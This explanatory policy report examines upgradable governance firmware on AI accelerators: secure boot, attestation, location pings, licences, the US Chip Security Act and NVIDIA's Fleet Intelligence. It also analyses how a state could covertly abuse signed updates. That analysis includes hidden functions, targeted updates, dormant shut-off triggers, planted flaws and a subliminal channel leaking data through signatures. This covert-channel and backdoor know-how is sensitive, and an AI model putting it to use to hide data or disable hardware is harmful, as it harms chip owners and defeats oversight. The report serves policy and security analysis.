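# Upgradable Firmware in AI Chips Built for Governance: Room for New Verification and the Risk of Hidden Control

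## What is firmware on an AI chip, and who can change it?

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. The best known are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the US company NVIDIA. Such a chip contains thousands of arithmetic units and a few small control processors that start it up, manage its memory and protect its secret keys. Firmware is the code that runs on these control processors. The chip's maker writes it and can usually replace it after the chip leaves the factory.

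Governance firmware is firmware that measures, reports or restricts a chip's location or use for a regulator or a treaty. A mandate is a law or rule that requires chips to carry such a function. The committee text of the US Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in late 2026, would accept a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled" mechanism against smuggling (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). If a mandate relies on firmware, a chip may have different functions five years after it is sold, and who decides on those changes depends on how updates work.

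### Silicon, firmware, driver and application

The silicon is the hardest layer to change. A new circuit requires a new design and a new production run, and older chips then take years to fall out of use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a rough estimate that adding a feature to all leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The estimate for older chips assumes that the world's stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. Slower growth would keep them relevant for longer.

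Application software is at the other extreme. A company that trains a model can rewrite its training program in an afternoon without anyone's permission. The driver, a program on the server's main processor that passes work to the GPU, is almost as easy to change. NVIDIA has published the source code of part of its driver, and outside researchers have modified that code to record what the driver sends to the GPU.

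Firmware combines properties of hardware and software. It is a file, so replacing it takes only a download and a restart, and Petrie and Aarne therefore count it among the fastest options to deploy. But if the chip has secure boot, a check at start-up, it will run only a file that its maker has approved. Petrie and Aarne add that signals inside the chip are harder to tamper with than signals outside it. Firmware's weakness, they say, is that it depends on whatever physical protection the chip already has.

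### One update, step by step

NVIDIA's H100 is a useful example because outsiders have studied how it starts. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process by intercepting traffic between the driver and the GPU and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. Three of the H100's control processors matter here:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the code that follows.
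- The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the chip and manages its resources.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) protects data in "confidential computing" mode, which hides a customer's work from the operator of the server.

All three run firmware. So does the graphics card's basic start-up system, the VBIOS.

A chip can use a hash function and a digital signature to check that firmware came from its maker. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Only the holder of a private key can compute a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. In the RSA scheme that the H100 uses, the signer takes the hash *h*, padded to a standard format, and computes *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, where *d* is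 the private exponent. The checker, which has only the public key (*e* and *n*), computes *s*^*e* mod *n* and accepts the signature if the result equals *h*.

According to Gu and colleagues and the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, an ordinary update to the GSP's firmware goes as follows.

1. NVIDIA's engineers write the code and compile it into binary files.
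2. They compute a 384-bit hash of the first file and sign it with a private key. This is the update key, the key whose signature makes a chip accept new firmware.
3. NVIDIA ships the files inside a normal driver release, and the owner installs the driver.
4. When the server powers on, the FSP runs code from read-only memory, which nobody can alter after manufacture. This code checks the FSP's own firmware. On some boards a separate security controller checks it as well.
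5. The driver copies the GSP files into the server's memory and sends the FSP a message with the location of the first file, its hash, a public key and the signature.
6. The FSP copies the file and checks the signature. If the check succeeds, the file runs.
7. The newly started code loads a second, larger file into the GPU's memory, checks that one too, and hands control to it.

Each stage of this secure boot verifies the next. No earlier stage verifies the first one, called the root of trust, so it has to be small, correct and permanent. On the H100, the root of trust is the FSP's read-only code, together with the external controller on boards that have one. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that hardware prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

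A public key that arrives with the file in step 5 does not by itself prove that the file is genuine, because an attacker could sign a malicious file and include their own key. A secure-boot design therefore needs a reference that the attacker cannot change, usually the maker's public key, or a hash of it, fixed in read-only memory or one-time fuses. The Linux documentation does not explain how the FSP makes this comparison, but Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

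The signature shows that NVIDIA approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the code does. If NVIDIA signs a file containing a function that the owner would strongly object to, the file still passes the check. Even a harmless repair written by the owner fails because it lacks NVIDIA's signature.

### Attestation

Secure boot works inside the chip, where neither the owner nor a regulator can see the result. Attestation makes the result visible by having the chip produce a signed statement of which firmware it is running.

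On the H100, attestation starts with a unique secret key that NVIDIA burns into fuses during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines this key with hashes of its firmware to derive another key, which it uses to sign an attestation report. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component or a configuration. A checking program on the server first verifies a chain of certificates leading back to NVIDIA and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then downloads NVIDIA's list of expected hashes and compares them with those in the report. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result also shows whether secure boot is on.

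This is good evidence that no third party has tampered with the firmware, but much weaker evidence that NVIDIA itself has not added an unwelcome function. NVIDIA signs the firmware, issues the certificates and publishes the expected hashes, so a release with such a function would pass as long as NVIDIA listed its hash. Most owners also cannot tell what the code behind a given hash does, because NVIDIA distributes most of the relevant code only in binary form. Gu and colleagues could not determine which processor produces the report, because NVIDIA named the FSP in a talk but SEC2 in its patents.

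### Writing, accepting and installing

Discussions of "who controls the firmware" often run together three powers that different parties can hold.

Writing an update takes engineers, source code and detailed knowledge of the chip. In practice, only NVIDIA has all three for the H100. A government agency could acquire them, or could give NVIDIA code to include, but the code would still be useless without a valid signature.

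Making a chip accept an update requires the update key but no programming skill. NVIDIA holds this key for its own chips. The issuing state, meaning the state that imposes a mandate and can give orders to the maker, would not need a copy of the key because it could order the maker to sign the update.

To make an owner install an update, someone must either control the server or put pressure on the person who does. A guide from AMD (2025), NVIDIA's main US competitor, shows how much is normally left to the owner. To update the firmware on AMD's MI200 accelerators, an administrator with full rights on the server has to run the update tool and then reboot. The tool comes with the factory version and several maintenance releases, and the administrator can choose among them or go back to an earlier one. AMD recommends the latest release because it includes all previous fixes, but the procedure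 doesn't require it.

An H100 owner can similarly delay firmware updates. The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so a server that keeps its old driver keeps loading the old firmware, but the owner also misses the repairs and improvements in the new driver. Returning to older firmware can be impossible. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out a return to version 1.7.1 or earlier for owners who use its secure AI features on eight-GPU Hopper systems with firmware 1.8.0 or later, and some chips enforce such limits with a stored version counter. The owner can never edit the firmware, because removing one function and keeping the rest would change the hash, and the signature would no longer match.

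Refusing updates also doesn't protect against functions already on the chip. The FSP has an interface for changing device settings without a firmware update. According to the Linux documentation, these settings include error correction, confidential computing mode and the configuration of links between GPUs. A governance function could likewise ship switched off and be turned on later without any of the seven steps above.

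Pressure on owners can be commercial or legal and need not involve a lock in the chip. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying the identity and location of its products. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power. NVIDIA had first offered Fleet Intelligence as an optional service, and it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The tool is server software that the customer has to install, so the requirement is an example of the third power used without the other two.

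Pressure on a chip's owner can also be technical. Petrie and Aarne describe modified firmware that would need occasional authorisation from the maker or a regulator to keep the chip running. The owner could still refuse the authorising party's requests, but the chip would stop working.

### Reporting and restricting

What a governance function can do to the chip's owner matters as much as who installs it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the proposals into mechanisms that give governments or auditors visibility and mechanisms that enforce rules. Those that enforce rules can restrict or stop the chip, while the others only report.

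Location checks are the standard example of reporting. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The result does not affect how the chip works. Fleet Intelligence is another example of reporting. When NVIDIA introduced it, the company described it as read-only and unable to modify a GPU's configuration. The released version uses NVIDIA's attestation service to confirm that each GPU is intact.

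*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two functions that restrict a chip's use, in addition to location checks. The first would limit how many chips can communicate at high speed, so that a buyer could not combine them into a cluster large enough to train a leading model. The exporter could change the limit later. The second is an offline licence that authorises a certain amount of work. A meter on the chip tracks how much of this allowance remains, and the chip slows or shuts off when it runs out.

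Petrie and Aarne argue that an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough for checking past use, because large-scale cheating would be discovered. A promise about future use is harder to secure, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break open the chip and remove the control. The enclosure would have to permanently disable the chip before that happened.

In practice, the line between reporting on a chip's use and controlling it is less clear. Petrie and Aarne suggest granting each new authorisation only if there is evidence that the chip has been used within the rules. The chip then cannot keep running without a report, even if the code that produces the report has not changed.

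NVIDIA's August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denies that the company's GPUs contain kill switches or backdoors. It supports optional software that the user controls, but calls a kill switch wired into the chip a permanent flaw. Signed firmware fits neither description, because the maker can replace it and the user does not control it. Even an accurate denial about the firmware on today's chips does not establish what the next signed release will contain. According to CNAS, some chip firms already offer "operating licenses" that let them deactivate certain features remotely.

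If a chip accepts signed firmware updates, whoever can sign them can add a check required by a future treaty, but can also add surveillance or a shut-off that no treaty mentions. Neither can be added later to a chip that accepts no updates.

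## What could a chip mandate add later through a firmware update?

The main argument for upgradable governance firmware is that rules on AI change faster than the chips in service. While a data centre is running the same accelerators, governments may sign a treaty or discover that an existing check is easy to cheat or a numerical limit is out of date. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a fixed limit would fall behind by a factor of 2^8, or 256, in four years. A maker can update the limit with one signed firmware release unless it is built into the silicon, where it is fixed for the life of the chip.

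A firmware update can use a chip's existing keys, counters or links in new ways, but it can't create them, so what a mandate could add later depends on what the chip already contains.

### Deployment time

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for new hardware combines the time needed to redesign chips with the time older chips stay useful. The design time is a rough guess because NVIDIA does not publish its engineering schedule, though some sources say a major change of architecture takes about three years. The second period runs from the launch of a new generation until the previous one is no longer useful for training leading models, and is based on data on installed NVIDIA chips from the research institute Epoch AI. If a maker started work in January 2027, chips without the feature would stay relevant until at least late 2030, and perhaps late 2034.

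Ansari cites another estimate, in which development takes 18 months to four years and wide deployment takes four more, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. The two estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent, because Onni Aarne worked on both.

A firmware update avoids the second period because it can reach chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne give no figure for how long a firmware change would take, but the chipmaker would still have to write and test the code for each model, and owners would have to install it.

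Engineers could also add hardware to existing servers. One candidate is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a proposed auditable processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that checks how an AI chip is used. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

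Petrie and Aarne also point out that companies plan to build very large data centres between 2025 and 2030 and may keep using them for AI development after that. Governments are unlikely to agree on detailed rules before most of the chips for them leave the factory, but with upgradable firmware they could settle the rules later.

### Location pings

The simplest function to add is a timed location ping. A server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs with its private key and returns. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. This works out to 150 kilometres for every millisecond. A slow network or a delay added by the owner makes the result less precise, but it can only make the chip look further away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the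 chip is within 1,500 kilometres and so cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away.

This works only if the silicon contains a unique private key that ordinary software cannot read and a processor that can sign with it. The H100 has both, since it already signs attestation reports. An update could supply the code that answers the ping.

A firmware update cannot improve the physical protection of a chip's key. Scher and Thiergart consider this protection the main security problem, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, for instance by answering pings from another device near the landmark server. They assume the cheater is a well-funded government, and they expect location checks against one to need new chips or a second processor beside each existing chip, and probably better protection against tampering. A smuggler is less likely to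 have the equipment to extract a key, so a firmware check could be good enough for export enforcement but too weak for a treaty between major powers.

A ping also cannot locate a chip that does not respond. The chip may be smuggled, broken or switched off, and only records or an inspection can show which.

### Firmware versions

The answer to a ping is only as reliable as the code that produces it, so a regulator would also want to know which firmware the chip is running. The H100's attestation report already includes this. A later agreement could have owners send the reports to an international body or list the firmware versions that chips may run. Neither change needs a new circuit. New firmware could also add settings to the report, such as the speed limit on the links between chips.

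A firmware update can add trustworthy attestation only if the silicon already has permanent start-up code that hashes the first replaceable file, and a signing key that the replaceable code cannot read. If the replaceable code computed its own hash, an altered version could report the hash of the genuine one. An update cannot supply these parts, because the update is the code that needs checking. Petrie and Aarne add that auditors may find it harder to confirm what firmware does on a proprietary chip than on a separate processor designed for inspection.

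### Operating licences

An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission that a chip needs in order to keep running. One version could work like this:

1. The chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the licensing body.
2. The licensing body signs the number together with an allowance, such as a quantity of computing work.
3. The chip checks the signature and the number, and adds the allowance to a counter.
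4. The counter falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip slows down or stops.

To enforce a licence, the chip needs a stored public key, a source of random numbers, and a counter that keeps its value when the power goes off. Without random numbers, the owner could use the same licence twice. Without a lasting counter, restarting the chip could restore a used allowance. A licence that expires on a date needs a reliable clock instead of a counter. The chip also needs anti-rollback protection, which rejects firmware older than a stored minimum version. Otherwise the owner could reinstall the last release that had no licence check.

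If the silicon has all of this, a maker could add licences to chips already in use. The licences would again be most vulnerable to physical attack. Petrie and Aarne warn that secure boot does not fully resist such attacks, and a licence check in firmware runs in only one or a few places on the chip, so an attacker has few targets.

An earlier hardware design by Petrie, which Ansari describes, spreads the licence check across thousands of small blocks. Each block verifies the licence independently and controls logic that the chip cannot work without. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Although the blocks would take up little space, no update can add them to a finished chip.

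### Limits on how many chips work together

Companies train large models on thousands of chips at once. The chips repeatedly exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model, and this moves far more data than sending out finished text. Scher and Thiergart see a control based on this difference as promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The outside link can carry answers to users but not enough data for the chips to join a larger training run.

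Exchanging gradients during training takes far more bandwidth than sending text. As a rough example, suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and each gradient value takes two bytes. One full exchange is then 200 gigabytes, which would take 200,000 seconds, or more than two days, over a link limited to one megabyte per second. A training run needs many thousands of these exchanges. The same link could carry 250,000 tokens (word fragments) per second at four bytes each.

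Firmware can impose such a limit only if the silicon can slow down every route out of the chip. The H100 already has adjustable settings for the links between GPUs, but an update that slowed only those links would still let data leave through the server's main bus and a network card, which has its own firmware and may come from a different maker. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a promising place for new checks, partly because companies other than the chip's maker may be able to modify it. Scher and Thiergart's version includes physical access to the chips and monitoring of them, as well as firmware.

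The right limit would also change over time, which is a good reason to keep it adjustable. If a new training method compressed each exchange a thousandfold, the two days in the example would shrink to 200 seconds. Scher and Thiergart expect progress in such methods to let smaller groups of chips, of around 5,000 each, train a large model together.

### Usage measurement

Measuring what a chip has been used for is the hardest of these functions. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on its links. New firmware could sign and report these totals. With some additional logic, a chip could also check them against a maximum set by a licence.

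Ansari nevertheless considers this the weakest approach against someone who wants to cheat. NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging, and firmware interfaces give access to them, so better code would not make them tamper-resistant.

The totals are also hard to interpret. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 10,000 of them would need about 29 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. No single chip's counter would show that anyone had crossed it. The regulator would need totals from all the chips, proof that none were missing, and a way to tell training from other work. Ansari reports that classifiers using data such as power consumption and network traffic have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. The operators of those data centres cooperated, and researchers have not systematically tested the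 classifiers on operators who disguise their work.

The alternative is a separate processor that monitors all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip, as in flexHEG. This would be new hardware, and Ansari notes that its effect on the chip's speed is still unknown.

Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. On-chip metering is in the third category, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and enforcement built into hardware are the mechanisms a treaty would need most, but they are also the least mature. Ansari suggests using the existing counters in the near term for domestic regulation of cooperative companies, and enclosed processors where more certainty is needed.

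Firmware updates can most easily add functions that help with export control. Treaty verification depends more on hardware that today's chips lack, which weakens the case for relying on firmware alone. A government that wants the option of treaty verification later would have to require suitable security processors, counters and enclosures now, before anyone has agreed on how to use them.

### The Chip Security Act

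The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is a test of how a real mandate might handle later additions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0, according to Bill Huizenga's office in *UNANIMOUS*. By August 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it and two other chip bills (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). It was not yet law at the start of December. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills that lawmakers wanted in the final defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

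The wording below comes from the version that Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed for the House defence bill in late June. The final text may differ. Besides software, firmware and hardware, Huizenga's version accepts "a physical security mechanism", and it gives four examples:

- periodic inspections or stock counts at the customer's site;
- periodic statements by a US-based company, or another body that the Secretary of Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips;
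- location pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- "various other mechanisms" that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

Only the third example necessarily involves software or firmware. The fourth is open-ended, so the Secretary could approve functions that nobody has built yet.

The Secretary would have to report to Congress within 210 days and require mechanisms on exported chips within a year. A review of possible improvements would follow within two years of enactment, then once a year for three more years. The reviews could go beyond location, because they would cover methods to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. After a review, the Secretary would have up to two years to require "enhanced" or "additional" mechanisms. As Rehman points out, the first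 additions might not become compulsory until four years after enactment. Additions from the last review could come as late as the seventh year.

Rehman compares the original bill with the version that the committee passed in March 2026. Huizenga's June version kept the longer deadlines and loosened one more duty:

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
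| First review of improvements | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Improvements the Secretary finds appropriate | "Shall" require | "May" require | "May" require |
| Rule on reporting failed checks | Compulsory, within 180 days | Compulsory, within one year | Optional, within one year |

The additions would apply only "at the time the product is exported, reexported, or in-country transferred". The Secretary could verify the location of a chip already installed abroad, but this provision would not require its owner to install a new function unless the chip changed hands or moved to another country. The bill therefore makes little use of firmware's main advantage, which is that it can be updated on chips already in use.

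The bill does not ban kill switches, though press accounts could easily give that impression. Nothing in it may be "construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The Act therefore does not compel the Secretary to require a kill switch, but it does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring one, and another clause leaves the Secretary's enforcement powers under other laws intact. The "construed to direct" wording also covers location checks that need physical changes to hardware, which steers the mandate towards software and firmware.

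No clause names who may write, approve or sign new firmware. None requires notice to the owner before an update or limits what a later release may contain. The closest provision is an instruction to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when developing new requirements. The Secretary may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. The chip's maker, which is subject to US orders, would therefore keep control of updates.

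### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, while Congress was debating the bill, NVIDIA announced its own optional location check, a service called Fleet Intelligence. The advertised benefits of the service's open-source program included finding overheated or failing parts. NVIDIA also repeated its denial of kill switches and backdoors, which Chinese authorities had suspected earlier that year. The company confirmed to Reuters that the service could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

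NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the tool. Its stated purpose was "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion", according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The service judges location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has given no start date. It also cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. By the formula above, a ping could show that a chip was within 20 miles of a landmark server only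 if the reply came within about 0.2 milliseconds, so the server would have to be in the same area as the chip.

In about a year, and without new hardware, software that any customer could decline effectively became a condition of supply for one group of buyers. Martin also quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US reseller with a base in Malaysia, where new US rules require a licence to import advanced chips. Rudometkin said the company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped it get approval.

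Fleet Intelligence is still easier to evade than signed firmware, because the customer controls the server the program runs on. NVIDIA plans to keep checking customers' sites in person. A later mandate could move the location code into the firmware, where owners could not edit it, but they would then also have less control over what the code did.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that NVIDIA's staff had answered technical questions about the safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. NVIDIA did not reply when the magazine asked it to confirm this, according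 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026).

Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, since he supports the bill and is describing unrecorded conversations. NVIDIA's announcement, less than three weeks after the interview, is stronger evidence. NVIDIA plans to make location checks compulsory for some customers, so it evidently thinks it can roughly locate the chips of customers who cooperate.

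The association's objection is more convincing for buyers who try to cheat. Foster's account does not show that a check would still work after someone extracted a chip's key. It also does not address side effects, which Huizenga's version of the bill leaves open by requiring its reviews to examine whether each new method slows chips down or introduces new vulnerabilities.

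## What could the state behind the mandate add in secret?

Because the issuing state can order a chip's maker to sign firmware, it can change what chips do abroad. Most such updates would probably be expected ones, such as a better location check. But the state could also use an update to add a function that the chip's owner never hears about.

No public evidence shows that a government has done this to an AI chip. The threat is inferred from how chips accept updates and from what states and hackers have done with other products.

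### Five ways to abuse control of a chip

Control over updates, licences and reported data makes five acts possible. They differ in whose help the state needs and what the owner could notice.

| Act | Whose cooperation the state needs | What the owner could observe | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden function inside a legitimate update | The maker, or anyone who holds the update key | A new firmware hash, as after any update | Surveillance or disablement |
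| Targeted update | The maker or key holder, and sometimes whoever delivers the file | Sometimes a hash that other owners do not have | Surveillance or disablement |
| Dormant function activated later | The maker once, then anyone who can send the trigger | Usually nothing before activation | Surveillance or disablement |
| Withholding updates or licences | The maker or the licensing body | Missing repairs, or a chip that slows down or stops | Disablement |
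| New use of data the chip already reports | Whoever receives the data | Nothing on the chip | Surveillance |

A hidden function is easy to deliver because owners install the file for its legitimate contents. Suppose an update improves the chip's replies to location pings. Its code could also record how busy the chip is and send the result out inside the replies. Some signature schemes mix a fresh random number into each signature. If the firmware generates that number, it can keep re-signing a reply until the last eight bits of the signature match the next eight bits of the hidden message, which takes 256 attempts on average. The signature would still be valid and look ordinary to an observer. One ping an hour would leak 24 bytes a day, which is far too little to copy a model but enough to report when large training runs start and stop. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described such "subliminal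 channels" in the 1980s.

Surveillance works only if data can be sent out of the building, so a data centre with no outside connection is fairly safe from it. A shut-off could still work there, because it can be set to trigger on a certain date or after a certain number of hours of use.

A targeted update is signed firmware that is delivered to, or active on, only selected chips. The maker can sign a special file and send it to one customer. That customer's chips then report a hash that no other chips report, which owners could notice if they compared hashes (a public log, discussed later, would make the comparison systematic). The maker can instead send everyone the same file, with code that reads the chip's unique identifier and acts only if that identifier is on a list. All the hashes then match, so only someone who analysed the code could discover the targeting.

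The state needs the maker's help only once if it hides a dormant function in the firmware. The trigger could arrive in a message that the owner expects, such as a location ping. The firmware could compare the ping's random number with a stored 256-bit value and shut the chip down if they match. The chance of an accidental match is one in 2^256, and the owner cannot tell a random number from a trigger that looks random. Attestation would not help the owner either, because the chip would report the same firmware hash before and after the trigger arrives.

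A state can act against a customer without adding any code, by ordering the maker to withhold updates or operating licences. Without updates, the chips keep running with known security holes. Chips that need licences stop working without them. The owner sees the effect but may not learn whether a technical fault, a commercial dispute or a government order caused it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that licences for individual devices would give a government substantially more power over individual users. They consider a lock based on distance from a landmark server less open to abuse, because whoever runs the server can choose which places to allow but cannot single out one chip in a permitted place.

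Data that a chip already reports can be put to a new use without changing the chip. This has happened openly with Fleet Intelligence, which sends measurements from each server to a portal in NVIDIA's cloud. It began as an optional service and is now a compulsory anti-smuggling check for overseas neoclouds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in the region must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

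In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, NVIDIA's chief executive presented Fleet Intelligence as technology to detect and prevent smuggling and said the company was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the US government (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He did not say in the testimony that NVIDIA hands over customers' measurements, and the company announced the new requirement publicly. NVIDIA publishes the source code of the program that runs on customers' servers so that outsiders can audit it. Auditors can establish which data leave the server, but not what happens to them afterwards.

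### How a state could get a valid signature

The state's most direct method is to order the maker to sign the firmware it wants. In the best-known attempt, in February 2016, a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. The FBI could not write its own system software for the phone because an iPhone refuses any without Apple's signature. The order described what this report calls a targeted update, a signed file that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode and would run only on that phone, which it would recognise by its unique identifier.

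The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which gives courts a general power to issue orders in support of their work. Apple refused, and estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. In late March the government withdrew its request because an outside party had found another way into the phone, and no higher court ruled on the order. In February, a different magistrate judge had decided in a New York drug case that the same Act did not allow the government to compel Apple's help. The dispute therefore left unsettled whether US law allows the government to compel signing.

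The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 forbids companies to reveal that they have received a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance. In February 2025 the press reported that the British government had used such a notice to demand access to Apple users' encrypted cloud backups worldwide. Apple did not confirm the order, but it stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain that month. In April a tribunal rejected the government's attempt to keep the basic details of Apple's legal challenge secret. The US director of national intelligence announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but press reports in October described a new order covering only British users.

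The British case is evidence that a democratic state can give a large technology company a secret order with worldwide effect. It is weaker evidence about chips, because the notice concerned stored data and the Act applies to telecommunications operators, a broad category that may not include a chipmaker.

Australian law bears more directly on targeted updates. A 2018 act lets the government require assistance from many companies that make communications equipment, its components or its software. The act prohibits orders to build a "systemic weakness", but the term doesn't cover a weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep its secrets, so foreign buyers would have similar reason to worry about Chinese accelerators with governance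 firmware.

A state may also get a chipmaker's help without a formal order. US chipmakers need export licences for many of their most valuable sales, and officials could press for help in return for granting them. Huang told the Senate committee that the government sets policy and that "NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully". He was talking about export rules, not secret firmware, but the remark illustrates how little independence a chipmaker can have from its home government.

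Instead of ordering a company to sign an update, a state could take the update key. In a footnote to a March 2016 filing in its dispute with Apple, the US Justice Department suggested that Apple might prefer to hand over its source code and signing key so that the FBI could modify the iPhone's software itself. The filing cited Lavabit, a small US email service. In 2013 the FBI had used court orders to obtain Lavabit's private encryption keys, and the founder closed the service. An appeals court upheld the sanctions against Lavabit in 2014 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the law allowed the demand for the keys.

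Keys can also leak. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and released two of its code-signing certificates, which other criminals used to make malicious Windows programs look genuine. These certificates were for Windows software, so they would not have made a GPU accept new firmware.

A state with a stolen or surrendered key could sign firmware without any of the maker's engineers knowing. But the file's hash would be missing from NVIDIA's list, so an owner who ran an attestation check would get a warning. Ordering NVIDIA to sign the file would involve more people who might talk, but it would leave less technical evidence because NVIDIA could also list the hash.

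A deliberate flaw would avoid both problems. The state could recruit or plant an engineer to make a small error in code that NVIDIA then signs in good faith. Anyone who knows about the error can later take control of the running firmware without a new signature. The attestation report still contains the genuine release's hash, because the chip computed it before the attack. If someone finds the flaw, it looks like one of the many honest mistakes in complex software. But rivals and criminals can also find the flaw and use it.

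Aarne and Petrie raise the same concern about the flexHEG processor. For this processor, they rejected a design in which each bloc of countries builds the controls for the other bloc's chips, because one bloc could hide flaws in the licence mechanism and use them to restrict the other's chips. They expect detailed joint review, with a written justification for every design choice, to make hidden flaws much harder to insert.

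### Four precedents

Two of the following cases involve deliberate or suspected weaknesses in cryptographic products, and two involve attacks through software updates. None is a proven example of a government forcing a maker to sign a harmful update.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed the Clipper chip in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. Each chip attached a "Law Enforcement Access Field" to its messages so that officials with the right stored keys could decrypt them. This access was public policy, so Clipper is a precedent for an open mandate, not a secret one. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

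In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could get around the backdoor and keep strong encryption that the government could not read. A checksum of only 16 bits protected the access field, so a user could try about 65,000 random fields until the receiving chip accepted a false one. The centre, which opposes the Chip Security Act, wrongly describes this as a flaw that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. Under a chip mandate, the closest equivalent to Blaze's attack is an owner who fakes the location check, not an outsider who breaks in.

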